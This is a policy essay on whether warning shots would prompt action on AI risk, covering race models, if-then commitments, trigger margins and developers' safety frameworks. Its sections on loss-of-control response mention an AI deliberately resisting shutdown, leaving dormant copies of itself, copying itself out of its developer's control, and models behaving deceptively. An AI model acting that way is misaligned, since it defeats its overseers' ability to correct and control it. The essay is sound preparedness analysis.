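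Grace replied to Yudkowsky in "Beyond fire alarms" (2021) that a fire alarm is the wrong model for how people come to act on large risks. She thinks they often respond as ambiguous evidence builds up and more people speak about it, without any single moment that gives everyone permission. Three of the eight groups in the smoke experiment also responded without an alarm. *Warning shots*, an essay by someone who has followed the debate for more than 15 years, offers some support. It describes concern about AI growing steadily and then very fast since the start of 2026, helped by incidents far short of a catastrophe. That is one person's impression, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will keep waiting for permission until the end.

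Grace's reply shows that people can act without an alarm, but not that they will act in time. Even a loud alarm might no longer work. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* points out that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they may not agree on what happened. If they disagree, the alarm would not give anyone the assurance that Yudkowsky describes.

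### What people would have to conclude

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, makes the related point that calling something a "warning shot" is already a conclusion. People see an AI system do something harmful or strange, and then have to decide whether it was a warning. Early failures may be clumsy enough to look comical. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* gives the Cold War as an example of how observers can disagree. Some people conclude from its nuclear near misses that the world was lucky, while others note that no city has suffered a nuclear attack since the Second World War and conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

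A 2026 essay by supporters of an immediate halt to frontier AI (the most capable systems) lists eight conditions that an event must meet to lead to effective action. It applies them to several possible warning shots, including a pandemic that someone causes with the help of AI.

| Condition | What it requires | Assessment of an AI-caused pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Plausible, since AI already lets more people attempt to develop dangerous pathogens |
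| Timely | It happens early enough for people to prevent something worse | Doubtful, since a pandemic could overwhelm governments while AI development continues |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what the audience believed | Yes |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI was involved, whether or not it was | Doubtful |
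| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Unlikely |
| Response available | Somebody has a workable policy ready | Left out of the assessment |

It is difficult to establish whether AI helped cause a pandemic. Even the origin of an ordinary pandemic can remain in dispute, as with COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza. A pathogen that somebody designed with AI might carry no trace of the AI's involvement. The AI company's records could help, but the company may not have kept the conversation, or may prefer to conceal it. A careful attacker would spread the work over several accounts or use a model that no company monitors.

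The authors doubt that the public would turn against AI even if investigators proved it was involved, because AI would probably help to develop the vaccines. Governments might well speed up its use in medicine. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, similarly suggests that companies could claim the real danger is AI in the wrong hands and ask for permission to build a better defence against pandemics. It adds that a superintelligence capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy mistake first. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a much weaker system, so people could easily treat it as a different problem.

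Other events fail as warnings for different reasons. Investigators could probably link an attack on a power grid or pipeline to AI more easily, since the speed of an automated attack leaves traces. But such attacks have been increasing gradually for years, which gives people time to get used to them. How much attention they get also depends on whom they inconvenience. A 2015 cyberattack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians but got little attention abroad outside security circles. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, did no physical damage but caused queues at petrol stations, and the White House got involved.

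If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, it would meet all eight only 17% of the time. That supports the paper's pessimism about any particular warning shot. But with five independent events like this, there would be a 60% chance that at least one met all eight, and people may also respond to several partial successes together. The paper acknowledges that progress might come in many smaller steps, but says there probably isn't time.

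Whether the condition about backlash is met also depends on the goal. If a pandemic led governments to stockpile protective equipment and monitor wastewater for pathogens, a planner who wants reserves would count that as a success, but the authors would count it as a failure because AI development would continue. The record is discouraging even by the planner's easier standard. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and the authors think societies have since bought surprisingly little of the protection available.

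Early writers on AI safety often assumed that no meaningful warning would come. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, considers that less likely now. It argues that whether an ambiguous event leads to good or bad policy depends on what people have prepared beforehand, and that almost nobody works on this. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests agreeing in advance which events would justify action. On this view, the eighth condition deserves the most attention because it is the one that planners can meet before anything happens.

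### Why a warning might not slow a race

Even a warning that everyone believes may not change what competitors do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, models two countries racing to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the country that deploys first, the leader, wins a prize *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each country *D*, including the one that held back. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

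leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected damage from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. Suppose deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80% and a catastrophe would do 1,000 in damage. Each country then deploys once the prize exceeds 12.5. A country that compared deploying with nobody deploying would wait until the prize exceeded 262.5. If a warning shot convinced both countries that the catastrophe would be twice as bad, the second threshold would rise to 512.5 and the first would stay at 12.5.

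In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive. Tan assumes that not deploying AGI gives no such protection, because the rival will deploy it anyway.

The result follows from that assumption, which is a strong one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country's restraint leads its rival to hold back too, in which case neither gains or loses anything. The threshold for deploying then rises from 12.5 to 37.5. It also now depends on the size of the catastrophe, so doubling *D* raises it to 62.5. A warning shot can therefore discourage deployment even if there is only a small chance that the rival will reciprocate, though each country's threshold stays well below 262.5.

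A warning shot might also change *π*. Besides showing how bad a failure would be, an accident could convince both countries that their systems are less safe than they had thought. If their estimate of the chance of safety falls from 80% to 40%, the threshold doubles to 25. This effect is small, since a country that expects a prize of 100 would continue until it thought the chance of safety was below 10%.

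Beliefs about the rival can have the opposite effect. If each country thinks its own system is half a percentage point safer than the other's, the threshold falls to 6.25, because each sees deploying first as a way to prevent the other's more dangerous deployment. A warning shot that doubles *D* strengthens this motive and reduces the threshold to zero.

| Assumption | Prize needed for deployment if the catastrophe costs 1,000 | Prize needed if it costs 2,000 |
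|---|---|---|
| Rival certain to deploy, 80% chance of safety | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Rival certain to deploy, 40% chance of safety | 25 | 25 |
| 10% chance that the rival also holds back, 80% chance of safety | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Rival certain to deploy, each side thinks its own system half a point safer | 6.25 | 0 |

The main question is whether one country's restraint can influence the other. Tan discusses a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model applies before a race begins, while his applies once it is under way. The distinction is fair, but restraint may still be possible later if each side can check what the other is doing. Tan himself thinks reliable monitoring could let a leading country slow down while its rival is far behind, although he expects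 a sprint near the end.

Countries could also use threats to make each other slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers a policy in which two countries each threaten to disable the other's most advanced AI projects, though this could lead to military escalation.

Tan accepts that a warning shot would matter if it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could require developers to put down a deposit that they would lose if they deployed an uncertified system, or require the winner to share the prize. An equal split would completely remove the incentive to deploy first. Such arrangements take a long time to negotiate, which is another reason to have them ready before a warning comes.

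### Stopping now or preparing to respond

People who expect no dependable warning disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Anyone who said it was too early to prepare should be able to produce a schedule showing when each task has to begin, and if they couldn't, they would probably be putting it off.

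Some supporters of this view, including those who set out the eight conditions, want an immediate halt to frontier AI. Like the pumping station's second pump, a halt would protect people whether or not a warning came, so it is worth more when warnings are poor. It would require a large sacrifice, because everyone would give up the benefits of better AI for as long as it lasted. It would also have to hold despite the race to build better AI. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged, so a halt would need monitoring and penalties as well.

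Others want governments to build the ability to respond to a wide range of AI emergencies. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats this ability as part of economic competition. He thinks damaging incidents may become a permanent part of life with AI, and that resilience should be central to any national AI strategy. This approach has more political appeal than a halt because it does not require anyone to stop developing AI.

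The disagreement is largely about whether people could regain control of a very capable AI system. *If Anyone Builds It* treats this as essentially impossible once a rogue superintelligence exists. If that is right, an emergency team could do nothing useful, and only prevention matters. If people could still defeat dangerous systems for some years, response capabilities could save many lives during that time. A government that is unsure has reason to build these capabilities, but should not expect them to replace prevention.

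### Planning by capability

Without a warning, it is hard to decide what to prepare for. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the country made plans for one. It then faced COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. The plans had not allowed for that, and the response was ineffective even though the planners had picked the right kind of disaster. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* to argue against ranking risks and preparing for the most likely ones.

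Suppose a plan for one particular disaster would prevent 60% of the damage from that disaster and none from any other, while a general plan with the same budget would prevent 20% of the damage from any disaster. If the disasters are equally harmful, the specific plan is better only if the planner is more than one-third sure that the disaster it covers is the one coming, and few forecasts about AI deserve that much confidence.

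Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from the capabilities a government would need. They first build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Each class has three axes with two options each, and they look for a scenario for every combination. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. Looking for every combination makes it harder to fill the library with variations on one threat. The US government once used 15 scenarios for national planning, and 12 of them were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

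Three axes give eight combinations for each class, or 32 in all, and the library has 28 scenarios. The researchers then list 65 capabilities, each an action and a target, such as containing an AI system's deployment. For every capability and scenario, a rater judges whether the capability would meet a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether it is necessary, with no substitute. The rater then scores its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

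Decision rules turn these ratings into priorities. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least moderately and does no severe harm to others. A "decisive-only" rule counts only those in which it could stop the crisis. Another rule applies only to the worst scenarios and counts the capabilities that have no substitute. A government can apply all the rules to the same ratings, so it doesn't have to decide its attitude to risk before collecting them.

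The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, each with at most two ratings. All but one usually needed preparation before a crisis. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, so a government with only half of them might not be much better off than one with none. Coordination within a government and between countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under the decisive-only rule, though, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios (about one of the 28), while containing deployment counted in 32% (about nine).

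Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if the ranking holds up, a government could act before it agrees on its goals. That may be too optimistic, because most of their rules use the same minimum score for effectiveness and so tend to produce similar rankings. The order changes under the one rule that raises this minimum, and a government that could afford only a few capabilities would want to know the order. Coordination still looks like a sensible place to start because it is inexpensive. The researchers recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking in advance that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

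They acknowledge the method's limits. Completing the ratings once would take 1,820 judgements, and raters would often be guessing because governments have never used many of these capabilities. Another team would choose different axes. Giving every scenario equal weight is not fully neutral, because the choice of scenarios then determines the result. Weighting them by probability would require the forecasting that the method tries to avoid.

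Other omissions matter more for a planner. The ratings give an order of priority but no budget, and they describe what a government needs but not what it already has. They also leave part of the timing problem unsolved, because they don't specify triggers for when to pay for a capability that is too expensive to keep permanently.

### Emergency plans for loss of control

Other researchers have written plans for a single type of emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to three kinds of AI threat, including loss of control. It draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing what will happen or when. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) emphasises getting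 organisations ready and coordinating them. It also recommends better protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system, because anyone who copies them can run the system elsewhere.

RAND has also rehearsed such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise about a robot insurgency, in which participants played senior US national security officials and recommended a response. An exercise like this can reveal, before a real emergency, who thinks they are in charge.

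Stix and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, focus on factors outside an AI system that an operator can restrict today, such as its purpose and the environment in which it runs. They avoid relying on predictions of what the system can do or will tend to do, because researchers do not yet understand either well enough. The same AI is less dangerous drafting letters on an isolated computer than running part of a power grid, whatever its hidden abilities.

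Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives the most detailed account of how to respond. He covers only cases in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Where it would be impossible, he recommends strengthening infrastructure beforehand to prevent AI from reaching that point. For example, a physical switch would let people shut down an energy plant without going through a computer. Where regaining control would be extremely costly but possible, he proposes two kinds of response, depending on whether an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it.

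Some losses of control would be accidental, as when many AI agents trade or compete for resources faster than people can follow. For these, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers modelled on the automatic halts in stock markets. The breakers disconnect the systems from each other and are quick to reset. An AI that deliberately resists control requires increasingly severe measures. Operators might first isolate it, then close networks and data centres, and as a last resort shut off the power. They would also have to remove the threat before restoring anything, since the AI might have left dormant copies of itself on other machines.

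Circuit-breakers seem worth the money, because they are fairly cheap and a false alarm would do little harm. But Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a drastic measure such as cutting power widely could endanger lives on an enormous scale, so a false alarm might itself cause a catastrophe. That risk makes backup supplies of food and medicine more valuable, because officials will be more willing to order a shutdown that people can survive. It also means that, even with preparation, somebody needs a good signal to decide whether the emergency is real, and he leaves detection and verification to others.

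Governments have adopted some of this, mostly the parts about monitoring and reporting. China has gone furthest in treating AI as a source of emergencies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend steps for AI providers from preparation to recovery. But they are only guidance, and China's current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems.

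The EU's voluntary code of practice asks AI developers to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report imminent threats to life within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. These reports are useful only if the officials who receive them can act on them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reporting laws do not specify how the state should verify a report, compel a company to act or contain the problem.

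International bodies could adapt some of their existing arrangements. Chatham House, a London think tank, suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to cover shocks caused by AI. This would not require a new treaty. The US government has favoured innovation over restrictive regulation, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that this is compatible with preparing to respond quickly.

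The UK already assesses its ability to respond to emergencies in general. Its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered 23 capabilities, and for the first time the government had a team look for weaknesses in the results. But the national risk register treats AI as a slow, chronic problem, so Mengesha and colleagues regard the assessment as the only existing way for the British government to prepare for a sudden AI crisis. They found that no department was responsible for working out which capabilities such a crisis would require.

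## The case for acting in steps as evidence arrives

Preparing for every possible disaster is expensive, and some protective measures cause harm. Some planners would therefore take the cheap measures now and delay the costly ones until evidence shows they are needed. Unlike planners who simply wait, they would decide in advance what evidence should prompt action and what that action should be. At the pumping station, the council would vote today to order the bypass as soon as the vibration passed a stated level, and would spend nothing on it until then.

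Waiting for evidence can save a lot of money. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year and the danger is ten years away, a company that starts now will spend $100 million before it needs the safeguard. A company that waits until two years before the danger will spend $20 million, or nothing if the danger never comes. But waiting works only if good evidence appears at least two years before the danger.

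Early warnings about AI may not give governments time to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work or that do damage, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to harm. Acting in steps is an attempt to avoid this dilemma by matching how demanding each measure is to the strength of the evidence for it.

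### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained the best-known version in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An *if-then commitment* is a promise that if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. If they aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or even stops developing it. The capability that triggers the commitment is called a *tripwire*. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later proposed six.

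His main example concerns a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights where terrorists are very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't manage this shouldn't release or even keep the model.

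People who disagree about the danger can still agree on a commitment like this. Someone who expects the capability next year will also expect the protections then, and someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than the tests. The commitment also gives a company's safety and security teams a list of what to build and a rough deadline.

The tests are hard to design. Ideally, researchers would give novices a laboratory and an AI model and see whether they could make a weapon, but that would be too dangerous. Developers mostly use easier tasks instead, such as answering questions about biology. These tests are better at ruling out a threat than at confirming one, because a model that fails an easy task is unlikely to manage the hard one, but a model that passes may still be far from dangerous. Karnofsky suggests that developers act when a model seems near the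 tripwire, which leaves a "buffer" in case it is closer than it looks.

Karnofsky thinks the method suits preventable catastrophes much better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He is also a participant in this debate, having helped the testing organisation METR develop the idea in 2023. He now works on safety policy at the AI company Anthropic, according to his Berkman Klein Center profile.

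### Resilience before restriction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want drastic measures to wait, but they are far more doubtful that anyone will need them. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its makers' intentions is a *speculative risk*, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research might settle it. Early that year, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurements settled which. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation would not tell us much about whether a war will happen.

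The cost-loss rule needs a probability. Car insurers can get one from past accidents, and poker players can calculate one from the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar cases nor a precise model, so their figures often differ by factors of ten or more. They also object to restricting people's freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

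They would put the money into *resilience*, the ability of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. They recommend early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, among many other measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They also favour making powerful AI widely available, so that defenders have it too. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

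Restrictions might not achieve much. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), the two researchers estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, keeping a dangerous model private gains only those few months. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws outperformed people long before today's AI. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems. The transition was still painful, and at one stage teenagers could bring down major websites. The researchers expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

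A few months to prepare can help a hospital, but they are of little use unless it already has someone ready to repair its software. The risk could also be large even if nobody can estimate its probability well, and resilience is of little use against a failure that nobody survives.

Resilience is also slow to build. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can order some restrictions. They think this is one reason governments have built so little of it.

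### How far below the danger a trigger must lie

Any measure that waits for a trigger needs the trigger to go off early enough. Suppose an AI capability doubles every *d* months, developers test for it every *I* months, and the response takes *R* months. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger level just after a test. Nobody notices for *I* months, and the response then takes another *R*. During that time the capability grows by a factor of

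2^((*R* + *I*)/*d*).

The trigger must be at least that far below the level at which the capability becomes dangerous.

The usual source for *d* is METR, which measures an AI system's *time horizon*. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Later estimates fall between these two figures. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months, using tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

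The table assumes that a response takes twelve months and that tests take place every four months. The last column shows what would happen to a developer that set its trigger for a doubling time of seven months.

| Actual doubling time | How far below the danger level the trigger must be | Delay if the developer had assumed seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 5 times | None |
| 4 months | 16 times | 3 to 7 months late |
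| 89 days | 44 times | 5 to 9 months late |

A cautious developer might set the trigger by assuming that the capability doubles every 89 days. If it then doubled only every seven months, the protections would be ready about two years before anyone needed them. Acting that early could be reasonable for safeguards that mainly cost money, but a halt to development would be hard to justify so far ahead, and competitors would not wait.

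With a doubling time of four months, cutting the response time from twelve months to six reduces the necessary margin from 16 to about 6. A company that has already built most of its protections can therefore wait for much stronger evidence. Testing every month instead of every four months helps less, reducing the margin from 16 to about 10. If officials insist on a six-month study to confirm the test result before anyone acts, the margin rises from 16 to 45. This is the evidence dilemma, because planners who want time to gather better evidence must start from weaker evidence.

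All of this assumes that somebody can measure the capability. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its recent time-horizon estimates by up to a fifth. If time horizons double every four months, that error equals less than six weeks of progress. The choice of success rate matters far more. METR's January table gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, a time horizon of 320 minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence from about the same period, puts the tasks that AI agents complete reliably at about half an hour. That more than tenfold gap equals over a year of progress at the same rate. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so for now nobody could reliably tell from them whether a model had reached a trigger set higher than that. A time horizon for software tasks is also at best a rough guide to whether a model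 can help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic has tried to keep a margin of this kind. The first version of its policy, from 2023, mentioned a sixfold buffer. That buffer was measured by the scale of the model, so it can't be compared directly with the figures in the table. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it did not design its tests in one area to establish the buffer, because it could not predict one confidently with its methods, and used rough estimates instead. It also finished one round of tests three days late and responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushing them. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone raises the necessary margin by about 70%. It may still have been the right decision, because a hurried test can miss a capability completely.

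### From High to Critical at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2023 framework is a clear example of tying a response to a trigger. OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, after allowing for safeguards. As Karnofsky describes it, the company could release only models rated medium or below, and continue developing only those rated high or below. It also had to protect the weights of any model with high capabilities. OpenAI has since revised the framework, and a critical rating now requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

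On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this classification as a precaution. A pilot scheme of trusted access for cybersecurity work began at the same time, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*.

Six months later, in early August, a few days of tests on an unreleased model, Astra, showed a large improvement in cyber capabilities. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, the next level, and said so the following morning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company then tested its safeguards and security controls more heavily. *Pacing model development in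 an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the finding and a security incident in July had made the company's work on monitoring and containment more urgent. OpenAI also paused some training.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it to the public two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions and reserved the most powerful cyber functions for a limited group. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these protections may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, so customers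 bear some of the burden of false alarms.

As Karnofsky would recommend, OpenAI had named the level in advance, acted when it could no longer rule the capability out, and spent the four weeks before release strengthening its safeguards. But a rating that had once barred further development no longer prevented a public launch. The 2023 rule might have allowed this too, since it scored models after safeguards. Under either version, the result depends on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI made that judgement about its own product.

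OpenAI went from High to Critical in just under seven months, so a protection that took a year to build would have been late if work on it had started at High. Other planners could face the same problem.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stricter promise and then withdrew it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own protections. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

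By early 2026 it was becoming hard to tell whether this trigger had been met. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one threshold, on the automation of AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the policy did not yet require one. That was a sensible response to unclear evidence, because publishing a report is much less disruptive than pausing.

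Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. It presented the new version as the result of more than two years' experience with the old one (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge to pause, partly because of competition. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

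The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The reasoning is similar in Tan's model of two countries racing to deploy AGI, where one country's restraint achieves little if its rival goes ahead anyway.

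Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't commit to it.

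Karnofsky had expected this difficulty. In 2024 he suggested that voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause", which would release a developer if a rival outside the agreement came close to building a more capable model. Anthropic's new condition looks similar but reverses the default. The 2026 policy requires the company to delay only if it can show that no rival is close, so it may continue when nobody knows how close its rivals are. An escape clause would require a delay in that case.

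The new policy requires more disclosure from Anthropic, which must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify them. Readers can learn more about the company's reasoning from these reports than from a statement that a model was below a threshold. But they can't use the reports to predict what the company will do next, which fixing a response in advance was meant to make possible.

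### Triggers that only the developer can read

Developers use different triggers. The four capability thresholds in Anthropic's current policy cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, the area in which OpenAI gave its first Critical rating. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined dangerous capability levels but left the company to decide case by case which protections went with them. If a government used these frameworks as its own early warning, the warning it got would depend on which company reached the capability first. The differences matter more now that, as GovAI notes, laws in California, New York, and the EU have drawn on these frameworks.

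People can also move thresholds as models approach them. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system showed apparently deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, or come close, and nobody paused, so the essay concludes that companies should pause now. An obvious weakness is that its author chose the conditions knowing that models would meet them. A clumsy but harmless system might also have met a condition as loose as "looks deceptive". But the argument is a fair test of whether people find a capability alarming only until they get used to it, and a dated, written commitment makes that habit easier to see.

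It is even harder for outsiders to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold. A model may perform better with different instructions or tools than it did in the test, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone can fully rule out a tripwire capability. The developer has the best access to the model but also the most to lose from a positive result. Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to read its risk reports and publish their opinions. The policy requires this only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the company's oversight trust asks for it. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, though the board and the trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

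Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that even well-designed triggers leave open the question that matters most to everyone except the developer, which is what happens after a trigger is met. A cloud provider or a power company doesn't know what an AI developer would do then, and the developer doesn't know what they would do. Some events also fit none of the policies' categories. For example, no company's policy clearly sets out how to respond if a model copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself.

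Competition makes the gap worse. A company that slows down bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit. Vague commitments are also useful to a company negotiating with regulators and rivals. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which players had to pool money to avoid a disaster. Contributions collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was, even among those who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. AI developers are in a similar position because they disagree about where the danger begins and don't know what the others intend.

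He proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what evidence would lead them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Officials would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts, and test them in exercises. The most sensitive parts could stay confidential. The registry could start in one country or with a few willing companies, because each plan reduces uncertainty for the other organizations.

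This step would cost little and be useful even to people who disagree about the size of the risk. But companies might file plans that they don't intend to carry out or can't. Mengesha suggests that they post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. If a company expected to gain $500 million by ignoring its trigger and saw a 50% chance of losing the bond, only a bond of more than $1 billion would deter it. If outsiders had just a 10% chance of proving that the trigger had been met, the bond would have to exceed $5 billion. Better outside testing would therefore increase the promise's credibility as much as a larger bond would.

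## How often warnings are false or seen only in hindsight

Precursor counts, triggers and reserves held for a warning all depend on somebody recognising the warning. Accident inquiries make this look easy because investigators already know which disaster they are explaining. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described the problem in her study of the 1941 Japanese attack on the American fleet in Hawaii, *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called evidence that points to a particular danger a *signal*, and the irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it *noise*. American officials had plenty of signals, some of them from Japanese messages they had decoded. They also had evidence of attacks in other places, some of which was correct. In June 1940, the army in Hawaii had gone on alert for a Japanese raid that never came.

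Suppose a company receives 500 worrying reports a year and has one disaster in ten years, and three of the reports foreshadowed it. Investigators will find those three and ask why nobody acted on them. But the managers had 5,000 reports to read over the decade, and only about one in 1,700 foreshadowed the disaster.

Once people know that something happened, they also tend to think it was more likely beforehand. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in 1995 with a story about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. They asked some participants to decide before any flood had occurred, and 24% said the city should take the precaution. Others had the same evidence about the risk but also learned that the city had decided against the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them judged the city negligent. Instructing participants to guard against hindsight made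 no significant difference.

Disaster reports are poor evidence of how reliable warnings are. A fairer test would count the same kinds of signal in periods when nothing went wrong, or use predictions people wrote down before they knew the outcome.

### Systems that recover more slowly

Statistical indicators seem to avoid this problem, because a computer can calculate them the same way every day. The best known is based on *critical slowing down*. A stable system returns to its usual state after a disturbance, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. If conditions push the system towards a *tipping point*, where it shifts abruptly to a different state, the bowl becomes shallower and the ball rolls back more slowly. New disturbances then arrive before the system has recovered from the old ones, so its fluctuations grow and each measurement looks more like the one before.

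The simplest model of this is a first-order autoregressive process:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *φx*ₜ + *ε*ₜ.

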